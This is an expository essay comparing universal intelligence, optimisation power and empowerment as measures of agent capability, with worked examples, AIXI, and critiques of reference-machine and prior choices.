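# Universal intelligence, optimisation power and empowerment: three ways to measure what an agent can do

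## What can be measured about an agent: performance, outcomes and influence

Universal intelligence, optimisation power and empowerment are three numerical measures of what an agent can do. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as a person, a bacterium, a chess program or a robot. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure of how much influence an agent has, from its current situation, over what it will later sense. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a measure of how well an agent does over an enormous range of tasks. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed a measure of how unlikely an outcome would have been if nothing had steered towards it. Each measure applies to a different object, so the three are not rival measurements of a single quantity.

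### The loop of action, observation and reward

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. To make this definition exact, they use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, which is whatever the agent can sense, and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the agent's current situation is. The agent then acts again, and can use the whole history of the exchange to choose its action.

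An agent has to find out what its goal is, and Legg and Hutter use reward to convey it because they did not want to assume that the agent understands language. A dog, for example, can't follow an explanation of a trick, but it can learn the trick if it gets a biscuit for doing it right. They acknowledge that this makes a low score ambiguous, since the agent may have been bad at the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

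Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the odds of each action, from everything it has seen so far. "Always guess one" is a policy, and so is "guess one until the coins start to look bent, then guess whatever has come up most". The definition doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choices, so a person pressing buttons has a policy just as a program does. An *environment* is a rule that gives the odds of each next observation and reward from the history of the interaction. Because the environment determines the rewards, it also determines the goal. If the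 player were rewarded for wrong guesses instead, the environment would be different even though the coins were the same.

*Value* is the total reward a policy can expect to collect in an environment, and here the timing of rewards becomes a nuisance. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round for good. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36. By round 640 they are level, and from then on the explorer is ahead. The usual fix is to discount, which means shrinking each reward by a constant factor for every round of delay. But a factor of 0.95 gives an effective horizon (the number of steps ahead that count) of about 20, and for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore drop the discount and admit only environments whose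 rewards can never add up to more than 1. Value is then simply an expected sum:

V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The coin game fits this rule if it lasts ten rounds and a right guess earns 0.1. With fair coins, "always guess one" has a value of 0.5, since exactly one head comes up half the time. "Always guess none" has a value of 0.25, and guessing at random has a value of 0.33. If both coins are bent so that each lands heads 90% of the time, the value of "always guess one" drops to 0.18, while "always guess two" has a value of 0.81. Value therefore depends on both the policy and the environment, so scoring a policy alone requires combining its values over many environments.

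### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Value doesn't measure how much an agent's actions affect its environment. A player of the coin game can win half the rounds even though the guesses have no effect on the coins. Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's effect using information theory, the mathematics of sending signals over unreliable lines, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

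Its basic quantity is *entropy*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introductory chapter on the measure of that name, explain it as uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it, or as the average surprise on observing it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, each with probability p(x), and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin 0. The number of heads in the Two Coins Game, with chances of ¼, ½ and ¼, has 1.5 bits. *Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Subtracting it from the original uncertainty gives *mutual information*, the average number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

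I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

A *channel* is anything with an input, an output and fixed odds of each output for each input. The mutual information between its two ends depends on those odds and also on how often the sender uses each input. In the lecture notes *Channel Capacity*, Roweis (2006) treats the odds as given and the sender's habits as free to vary. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any choice of habits can achieve:

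C = max I(X;Y), over all input distributions p(x)

A wall switch wired to a lamp is about the smallest channel there is. Suppose first that it works perfectly. Someone who uses both positions equally often gives the lamp an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the switch position removes all of it, so the capacity is 1 bit. Now let the switch misfire 10% of the time, so that the lamp does the opposite of what the position calls for. For a two-way channel with misfire rate f, MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives the capacity as

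C = 1 − h(f), where h(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f))

At f = 0.1, h(f) is 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47, which leaves a capacity of 0.53 bits. This is lower than the 0.9 one might first guess because someone watching the lamp doesn't know which flips misfired, and would need more information to find out.

MacKay explains that sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to about 3%, at a third of the speed. Shannon proved that, over long enough messages, better codes can bring the error rate as close to zero as one likes at any speed below capacity, which here is 0.53 bits per flip. With such a code, sending a thousand bits would take about 1,900 flips of the bad switch.

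If the wire is cut, the capacity is 0, because the switch's position no longer affects the odds that the lamp is on. The capacity is also 0 if the switch misfires 50% of the time. If it misfires every time, the capacity is a full bit, because the lamp always does the opposite of what the switch indicates. Capacity depends on whether different actions have different effects, regardless of how the switch is labelled.

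Capacity also describes what someone *could* do. A person who turns a perfect switch to "on" one time in a hundred puts only 0.08 bits into the lamp on average, yet the capacity is still 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity is also causal in a way that mutual information is not. Suppose someone always turns a dead switch on at dusk and off at dawn, and a lamp on a timer follows the same hours. The switch and lamp would have high mutual information because their recorded states always match, even though the switch does nothing. To find the correct capacity of 0, somebody has to set the switch at arbitrary moments and watch the lamp. Salge and colleagues therefore define empowerment using the probabilities that hold when someone intervenes to force the action.

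### Policies, outcomes and situations

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence scores a *policy* by combining its value in every computable environment, with more weight on the simple ones. Yudkowsky's optimisation power scores an *outcome* by the improbability, in bits, of getting something at least as good without any steering. Empowerment scores a *situation* by the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions, starting in that situation, to its later sensor readings.

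Someone who wants light is in the room with the lamp. Their empowerment is 1, 0.53 or 0 bits, depending on the wiring, and would be the same if they wanted the dark. If the lamp ends up on, and would have been on half the time without anyone touching anything, the optimisation power is 1 bit. This room alone isn't enough to determine their universal intelligence, which also depends on how the same policy would perform in all other environments.

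Yudkowsky's example is a switch that determines whether the world survives. Forcing it from an unknown position into the right one also counts as one bit of optimisation, because the measure depends on how small the target is, regardless of the stakes.

A story from Legg and Hutter shows that a sensible policy can have a worse outcome than a poor one. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes" every time, but on that note, unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says it. A dim player who never spotted the pattern may say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter want the sensible player to score higher, so they average over environments in which acting on the simplest reading of the evidence mostly brings more reward. A single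 lucky result has little effect on that average.

Measured optimisation power can depend on an agent's position as well as on luck. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, and Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimisation in an arbitrary domain. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A rich fool and a poor genius might bring about equally improbable outcomes, and an observer could not tell them apart from the number alone. Empowerment has the opposite limitation, because it measures the means available to an agent but not what the agent does with them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, liken the calculation to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body.

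The measures also require different inputs. Optimisation power requires a preference order over outcomes and a *baseline*, the distribution used to measure improbability. Universal intelligence requires a weighting of environments. Empowerment requires no goal, but someone must choose a horizon and decide what counts as the sensor. The choice of sensor can determine whether an agent has any empowerment. In the coin game, a guess has no influence over a sensor that reads only the coins, but it has some influence over one that also registers the payout.

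### Why anyone wanted a number

Legg and Hutter wanted to compare agents as different as humans, dogs, flies, robots, chat-bots and prediction algorithms. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, which doesn't work well for machines because some may outperform others by orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes every year. Tests of particular skills also become outdated. Feats of memory and arithmetic once looked like hallmarks of intelligence but are now trivial for a computer, and by 2007 computers had largely mastered chess through brute-force search. Legg and Hutter therefore looked for an absolute scale that doesn't refer to any particular body, sense or task.

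Klyubin and colleagues objected that people who build adaptive systems usually have to design and tweak a new utility function, a score for how desirable each situation is, for every case. Animals seem to manage without that. Evolution's main feedback is death, which is sparse and comes too late to help the individual, so perhaps organisms carry some more general signal of which situations are good to be in. The 2005 paper draws on the board game Othello, where players improved markedly once they noticed the value of *mobility*, the number of moves open to them. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in the bank all resemble mobility because they give whoever has them more options.

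The aim of empowerment was to explain and generate sensible behaviour where nobody has specified a goal. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't thought through when they might need it. In the same chapter, written eight years into the research programme, they acknowledge that the biological hypotheses behind empowerment still lacked conclusive support. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025), a primer on measures of this family, still gives essentially the same definition of empowerment.

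Yudkowsky also wanted an explanation, but he starts from goals, which Klyubin and colleagues do without. If an outcome ranks very high in some preference order and would hardly ever arise by chance, that is evidence that an optimiser produced it. Because one can invent a preference to fit any outcome, even a random string of thirty coin flips, he requires that describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the total description of what happens, including the length of the description of the wants. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is shorter than any description of what the coin wants. Describing something in terms of goals is useful when an observer can predict a narrow final result but not the intermediate steps.

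Other researchers have used these measures for a third purpose, to limit or direct an optimiser too capable for people to check step by step. A rule such as "gain no more influence than the task needs" can't be applied until someone defines how to measure influence. Legg and Hutter, Yudkowsky, and Klyubin and colleagues were not trying to supply such a rule. Empowerment comes closest, because Klyubin and colleagues intended it to guide behaviour, but an agent that follows it seeks more influence for itself, which is nearly the opposite of a limit.

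## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter built their measure by expressing one definition mathematically: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter (2005) arrived at this definition in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* by comparing and combining definitions from experts on human intelligence. The experts did not agree, but most of their definitions described someone who deals with an external world, can succeed or fail in it, and has to learn because they don't know in advance what they will face.

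Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as planning and abstract reasoning. Their definition doesn't specify which abilities produce it, because a machine might succeed through some that humans lack.

### From the sentence to a sum

The agent in the sentence becomes a policy, its goals become rewards, and its "ability to achieve" becomes value, with the total reward capped at 1. Legg and Hutter also considered replacing the cap with a discount that multiplies the reward in round *i* by 1/*i*². Under that discount, an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, much as *k*-year-old people seldom plan more than about *k* years ahead. They preferred the cap because it was simpler and more general. With the cap, the trade-off between early and late rewards depends on the environment, since some environments give most of their reward immediately and others give it slowly.

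Legg and Hutter wanted "a wide range of environments" to mean the largest class that would still work. They used the chess computer Deep Blue to show what a narrow range misses. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

Legg and Hutter admit only *computable* environments, those for which some program can calculate the odds of the next observation and reward. The class of all possible rules for these odds would be too large. Some have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test, and most have no pattern for an agent to learn.

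Computable environments can still involve chance, and they can be of any complexity. No program can predict a typical run of coin flips, but a very short one can assign each side a probability of one half. Critics objected that the real universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter replied that no known law of physics falls outside the computable class, and that even if one did, an agent able to handle computable worlds would probably still do well in ours.

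### Weighting by complexity

Infinitely many environments are computable, so they can't all have the same positive weight in a sum. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. On the test, 58 counts as wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

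Complexity depends on the environment itself, while difficulty depends on how complicated the simplest good policy is. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment, with an intricate web of relations between actions and observations, that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that does nothing gets a perfect result there. Conversely, the rules of Go are short, but good play is complicated. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because an agent that applies Occam's razor is comparing models of its environment, and the weights should favour agents that make this comparison well.

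To make "simple" exact, they use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal computer, the reference machine U:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it with a loop. Most strings can't be shortened much, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore shrink by more than ten bits. K is uncomputable, because no general method can tell whether a shorter program that is still running will ever stop and print the right string.

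An environment is a rule and not a string, so Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments and take K(μ) to be the complexity of the environment μ's number. Each extra bit then halves the weight, which makes the weight of an environment 2^(−K(μ)). The universal intelligence of a policy π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments with total reward of at most 1. The reference machine accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1. A different reference machine would change K by at most a fixed number of bits, though that can be enough to reorder some agents.

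An environment that needs ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) also objects to the very high weight on the simplest problems, and adds that test builders would rather choose problems by difficulty.

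### Three environments and eight keys

A version of the measure with only three environments can be calculated by hand. The agent has a keyboard with eight keys and can press ten times. Each rewarded press gives 0.1, so the total reward can't exceed 1. In the first environment only key 1 gives a reward, and in the second only key 5 does. In the third, every press has a one-in-eight chance of a reward, whichever key it is. The weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as they would be if the shortest descriptions of the three environments took 1, 2 and 2 bits.

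| Policy | Key 1 pays (weight 1/2) | Key 5 pays (weight 1/4) | Random pay (weight 1/4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press keys at random | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Always press 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.281 |
| Always press 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.531 |
| Try keys in order until one pays, then repeat it | 1 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.681 |
| Press 1; if it doesn't pay, switch to 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.756 |

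The policy that tries keys in order gets 0.6 in the second world because its first four presses earn nothing and its last six each earn a reward. It beats both fixed policies overall because it can adapt.

"Always press 5" and "always press 1" are equally rigid, and each is perfect in one world and useless in another. Their scores differ by 0.25 only because the worlds have different weights. Swapping the weights of the first two worlds would swap the two scores.

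The last policy has the highest score possible here. No first press is certain to earn a reward in both of the first two worlds, so any policy must waste a press in at least one of them, and it is better to waste it in the world with less weight. If key 1 earns no reward, the first world is ruled out. The second world then has a probability of 53% and the random world 47%, so key 5 is the best choice. This policy uses the measure's weights as its initial beliefs and updates them as evidence comes in.

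### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter compare a series of increasingly capable agents to check that the full measure ranks them sensibly. They can't calculate the scores, so they argue from the kinds of pattern each agent can exploit.

Legg and Hutter expect an agent that acts at random to score low, because it exploits no pattern. Its score isn't zero, because some environments give reward regardless of what the agent does. Deep Blue also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment.

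The next agent is a simple table learner. For each observation, it records the average reward that followed each action. It picks the action with the highest average 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Legg and Hutter argue that it beats the random agent in almost every environment, and that it ranks above Deep Blue because it learns basic regularities that a chess program misses.

They then describe an environment in which the table learner does badly. The agent has two actions, "up" and "down", and observes only its reward. In round *k* it earns 2⁻ᵏ only if its latest action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate. The table learner can't discover this because its table doesn't record its previous action. Once an action has earned a reward, the learner tends to repeat it and switches only when it occasionally moves at random. It can even earn less than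 the random agent, which switches half the time. The ranking of these two agents therefore depends on the sum over all environments. Legg and Hutter give a plausible argument for their ranking but don't prove it.

A learner that keeps its records by the last two actions, observations and rewards can solve the alternating world, because it can notice that "up" is rewarded after "down" and "down" after "up". It still fails in a world modelled on a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom of the slide can rest for a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴ or climb for no reward. An agent at the top always slides down, for a reward of 2⁻ᵏ. Starting at the bottom in round 1, resting forever gives a total reward of 1/16, and climbing at every opportunity gives 1/3. An agent that looks only at the next reward will rest, because climbing gives no immediate reward.

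The last of the simple agents chooses its action by adding up its estimates of the next *two* rewards, so it learns to climb. Legg and Hutter could extend the memory and lookahead further, but they acknowledge that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They don't know where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing input from human senses, and a person might not score highly compared with some learning algorithms.

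At the top is AIXI, an agent that Hutter had already defined. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it in two steps. The first is to combine all the environments into one *mixture*, which amounts to a lottery that draws an environment with odds given by the weights and then runs it. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in this mixture. Value is an expected sum, so a policy's value in the lottery is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

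V(π, mixture) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ) = Υ(π)

The policy with the highest value in the mixture therefore has the highest universal intelligence. AIXI would keep every computable environment as a hypothesis, give more weight to the hypotheses that had predicted its experience well, and choose the action with the highest expected total reward across all of them. The last policy in the keyboard example is AIXI for a universe of three worlds. Like AIXI, it isn't the best policy in every world, since "always press 5" beats it in the second.

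No computer can run AIXI, because K is uncomputable and the planning would be infeasible even if it weren't. AIXI's top rank is also not independent evidence that Υ is a good measure. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that, for AIXI to rank highest, it and Υ must use the same reference machine. Legg and Hutter also cite a proof that AIXI converges to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites later results showing that a badly chosen universal prior can prevent this.

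The lowest score goes to an agent that minimises reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls this agent AIXI's "twin sister" and observes that a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns either agent into the other. With a suitably symmetric prior, random behaviour scores 1/2, so a score near zero would indicate a very capable agent that was minimising reward.

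### Look-up tables, limited resources and the source of reward

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Such a machine could presumably get a high Υ. Legg and Hutter accept this, because they don't care whether an agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments does so through a clever algorithm or a lookup table. They give a similar answer to John Searle's argument that a system can behave intelligently without understanding anything. Understanding is relevant to their purpose only if it improves performance, in which case it already raises Υ.

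This reply seems right for measuring what an agent can do, though it may not satisfy someone who wants to know what intelligence *is*. Formally, a policy is a table that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible history, so the definition cannot distinguish agents that actually work by look-up from those that don't.

A related objection is that intelligence should mean doing well with limited resources. The AI researcher Pei Wang, for example, defines it as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter answer that including resource limits in the definition is either superfluous or wrong. If limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent faces them anyway. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that no one would call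 a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They regard intelligence per unit of computation as a separate, important quantity. They also point out that one kind of efficiency raises an agent's Υ, since an agent that learns from fewer observations starts collecting reward sooner.

The first half of this answer is weaker than it looks, because the agent and the environment take turns in the formal set-up, and the environment stays the same while the agent thinks. An agent that needed a thousand years for each move would not be penalised, although in the real world it would rarely act in time. A commenter on the forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* quotes an alternative from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that adjusts an agent's success for the computation it used.

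Reward raises a different problem, because the universe doesn't provide rewards. Pain and pleasure arise inside an animal, so perhaps reward should belong to the agent. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent in full control of its rewards could simply give itself the maximum, somewhat as people can by taking drugs, and the framework would become meaningless. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) had already described the arrangement they considered most accurate, in which a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment interprets the environment's state and issues rewards. They merged the goal system into the environment for simplicity. If it were kept separate, the cap on total reward would be a property of the goal system rather than of the universe.

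The forum poster asks for a version based on utility functions, which score states of the world directly. A commenter objects that an agent often can't observe the full state of the world, and that without a cap the totals being compared might be infinite. The reply about a goal system makes the framework coherent, but it also confirms that Υ measures how well an agent serves goals that someone else has set. An agent that ignored the reward signal and skilfully pursued its own project would score poorly.

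### No Free Lunch and Occam's razor

In the late 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Bruce Edmonds argued that these results, known as the "No Free Lunch" theorems, make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply because universal intelligence isn't a uniform average.

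If every possible pattern of payments over the ten presses in the keyboard example were equally likely, past payments would carry no information about future ones, so every policy would have the same expected reward, as in the random world. Legg and Hutter accept that a more general theorem might limit the scores of *computable* agents, though they knew of none. Their reply to Edmonds is correct, but it means that the differences between agents' scores depend on the non-uniform weights, and therefore on the case for Occam's razor.

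The economists Dominitz and Manski dispute that case in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but they reject the appeal to simplicity. They find the word vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists, they argue, find simplicity and complexity side by side, as when elementary particles make up galaxies. They accept that simpler machine learning models can generalise better to new data, but this doesn't require the truth to be simple.

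The charge of vagueness has little force against Υ, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact for a given reference machine. Dominitz and Manski also criticise scientists who use Occam's razor to pick a single hypothesis and drop the rest, but AIXI keeps every hypothesis that the evidence allows. Their doubt about whether simple worlds are more likely is harder to answer. Part of the preference for simplicity is unavoidable, because weights on an infinite list can add up to 1 only if they eventually become tiny as descriptions get longer. But this doesn't justify halving the weight with every bit, or any particular order among the worlds near the top of the list.

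Dominitz and Manski point out that Υ has the form of a Bayesian expected welfare, with Legg and Hutter's weights as the subjective probabilities. Decision theory also has criteria that need no probabilities. *Maximin* selects the choice with the best worst-case result. *Minimax regret* measures how far each choice falls short of the best available one in each case, and selects the choice whose largest shortfall is smallest.

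These criteria change the ranking of the keyboard policies. Under maximin, pressing at random ties with trying the keys in order, since both get 0.125 in their worst world, and the two fixed policies come last with 0. Under minimax regret, the largest shortfall is 0.4 for trying the keys in order, 0.875 for pressing at random and 1 for "always press 5". Pressing at random therefore beats "always press 5" under both criteria, although it has a lower Υ.

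However, neither criterion would work over all computable environments. Some environments never give any reward, so every policy has a worst result of 0. Others give reward only to agents whose first *n* actions match a secret password. For any policy, including AIXI, there is some password of length *n* that it almost never enters, so every policy's largest shortfall approaches 1 as *n* grows. A measure over a class as broad as Legg and Hutter's therefore needs some kind of weights to distinguish between agents.

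Dominitz and Manski would narrow the class instead. They suggest regarding intelligence as the ability to specify a *realistic* set of possible worlds, one based on all the credible information and no further assumptions. They concede that "credible" and "realistic" are unclear. Their proposal might describe good judgement better than Occam's razor, but it doesn't yet provide a numerical measure.

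### What a high score implies about affecting the world

An agent with a very high Υ must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. It can work out how an unfamiliar world responds to its actions and use that knowledge to get a specified result. This is a large part of what people mean by a capable agent. Legg and Hutter argue that such a machine would be impressively powerful whether or not people call it intelligent.

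The score reflects an agent's effects only through reward. In the random world of the keyboard example, no policy can affect its reward, so this world adds 0.03 to every score. Scores differ only because of worlds where actions change the expected reward. If key 5 also flooded the building, the value of pressing it would stay the same unless the environment reduced the reward for flooding. Two policies can therefore have identical scores in every environment even if one changes its surroundings far more than the other.

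Υ is also an average over worlds that mostly don't resemble ours. Our own world, with its physics, history and people, presumably has a very long description and therefore a tiny weight. An agent that was extremely effective here and nowhere else would score almost as low as Deep Blue. The forum post's proposal is to update the weights on data from our universe before scoring any agent. A commenter responds that the agent is supposed to learn about the universe by itself. Legg and Hutter's weights suit a measure of how well an agent copes with an unknown world, while updated weights suit a different measure, of how much it could do in this one.

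Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, use the score as a conceptual rather than literal scale. They place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI along it, with AIXI as the endpoint that computable systems can only approach. They acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that have to work in ours. One could count only tasks of human interest, but doing so strictly would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. Chen, a philosopher of intelligence, also in 2026, still found no definition of intelligence that researchers widely accept.

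The framework also treats the agent as separate from its environment. The agent sends out actions and receives observations and rewards, but nothing in the environment can alter its policy. AIXI can't avoid this separation, because it is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. It can learn what its actions do to the world, but, as Genewein and colleagues explain, it can't consider itself or other AIXI agents part of that world. They cite a framework by Meulemans and colleagues (2025) that addresses both problems by letting an agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

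## Reference machines and the attempt to build a test

Legg and Hutter measure the length of programs on a universal computer called the reference machine. Changing the machine shifts every complexity by at most a constant, but this can change which of two agents ranks higher. Turning the definition of universal intelligence into a test requires choosing a machine.

### How a constant reverses a ranking

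One universal computer can run another's programs if each program starts with a translator, a fixed piece of code that makes the first computer imitate the second. If the translator has c bits, anything with an n-bit program on machine V has a program of at most n + c bits on machine U:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

A second translator gives a similar bound in the other direction. The constants don't depend on x, so the choice of machine usually makes little difference for objects whose shortest programs are very long.

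In some cases, changing the reference machine drastically changes a string's probability. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million coin flips, which almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary computer. He then describes a second computer that prints this string when its input is 0, and treats any input beginning with 1 as a program for the ordinary computer. The second computer is still universal, and ordinary programs need to be only one bit longer to run on it. But when fed random bits, it prints the string with probability greater than 1/2, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) for the ordinary computer.

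Universal intelligence is especially sensitive to such changes because short programs carry most of the weight. A difference of c bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2ᶜ, which for a 100-bit translator is about 10³⁰. Much smaller differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose a new machine gives the three keyboard worlds weights of 0.05 (key 1 pays), 0.90 (key 5 pays) and 0.05 (random pay). The scores of "always press 5" and of the learner that tries the keys in order are now

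always press 5: 0.05 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.906

learner: 0.05 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.596

With the original weights, the learner scored 0.681 and the rigid policy 0.281. No weight has changed by more than a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits, yet the rigid policy now beats the learner because it happens to start with the right guess. Learning still has some use, since a policy that presses 5 first and switches to 1 if nothing comes would score 0.951.

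Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a predictor with a universal prior makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and that changing the machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes. A predictor can recover from a bad start because it sees the right answer after every guess. An agent sees only the results of the actions it took, and it can lose all later reward through a single bad action. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI cannot have a comparable guarantee.

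### One favoured environment, or none

Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) gave the first clear demonstration of the problem, soon after Legg and Hutter published their measure. It shows that for any chosen environment there is a universal machine on which that environment almost entirely determines the score. The machine runs the chosen environment when the program is the single bit 1, and passes a program on to an ordinary universal machine only if the program begins with n + 1 zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others have a combined weight of less than 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 20, an agent's score is half its value in the chosen environment plus less than a millionth. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's ranking to near the top.

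Hibbard also considers giving equal weight to all environments of the same size. He replaces programs with finite state machines, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the universe itself would be a finite state machine if it holds at most 10⁹⁰ bits, as the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates.

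Hibbard gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states and admits only those that never return to an earlier state. Every agent then gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. To prove this, he pairs machines that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. An agent reaches that state at most once, and everything it experiences beforehand is the same in both machines, so it can't know which reward to expect.

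This is a No Free Lunch theorem for agents that interact with their environment. Hibbard argues that its central assumption holds in the real universe, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the exact state of the world from recurring. People can still predict the future because new situations resemble old ones. A useful measure therefore has to give more weight to environments where the past helps predict the future. Universality alone doesn't guarantee this. Hibbard notes that if Legg and Hutter's measure counted every program rather than every distinct environment, someone could build a universal machine on which all agents scored almost the same.

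### Two priors that defeat AIXI

The most thorough criticism comes from Leike and Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. They use discounted rewards and rescale value to lie between 0 and 1. They then construct two universal priors that each give every computable environment a positive weight, as the theory requires.

The *indifference prior* makes every policy equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime, which counts rewards only up to some round m. The reference machine reads the first m bits of each program as a secret key and the rest as an ordinary environment program. If the agent's actions are 0 and 1, each 1 in the key reverses the agent's action in the corresponding round before the environment receives it. Since all keys are equally likely, the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. Similarly, if someone secretly rotated the keyboard's eight key assignments by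 a random amount before every press, every policy would score 0.125 in all three worlds.

The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI obey an arbitrary policy. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, the weighted combination of all environments that AIXI uses as its model of the world. They add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture is

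ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The environments in ξ keep positive weights, so ξ′ is still universal.

The proof compares what the agent expects from obeying π with what it expects from departing from it.

- While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations and rewards, so no experience can favour one over the other. The agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%.
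- If the agent keeps following π, it expects the value that π would have under ξ.
- If the agent departs from π, it expects nothing from ν. It expects at most 1 from ξ, in which it has about 1% belief. Departing is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than 0.01.

AIXI therefore follows π for as long as π has an expected value above 0.01. This is the best choice given the prior, so AIXI hasn't made an error. The threat may be empty, but AIXI could find that out only by taking an action it expects to be ruinous.

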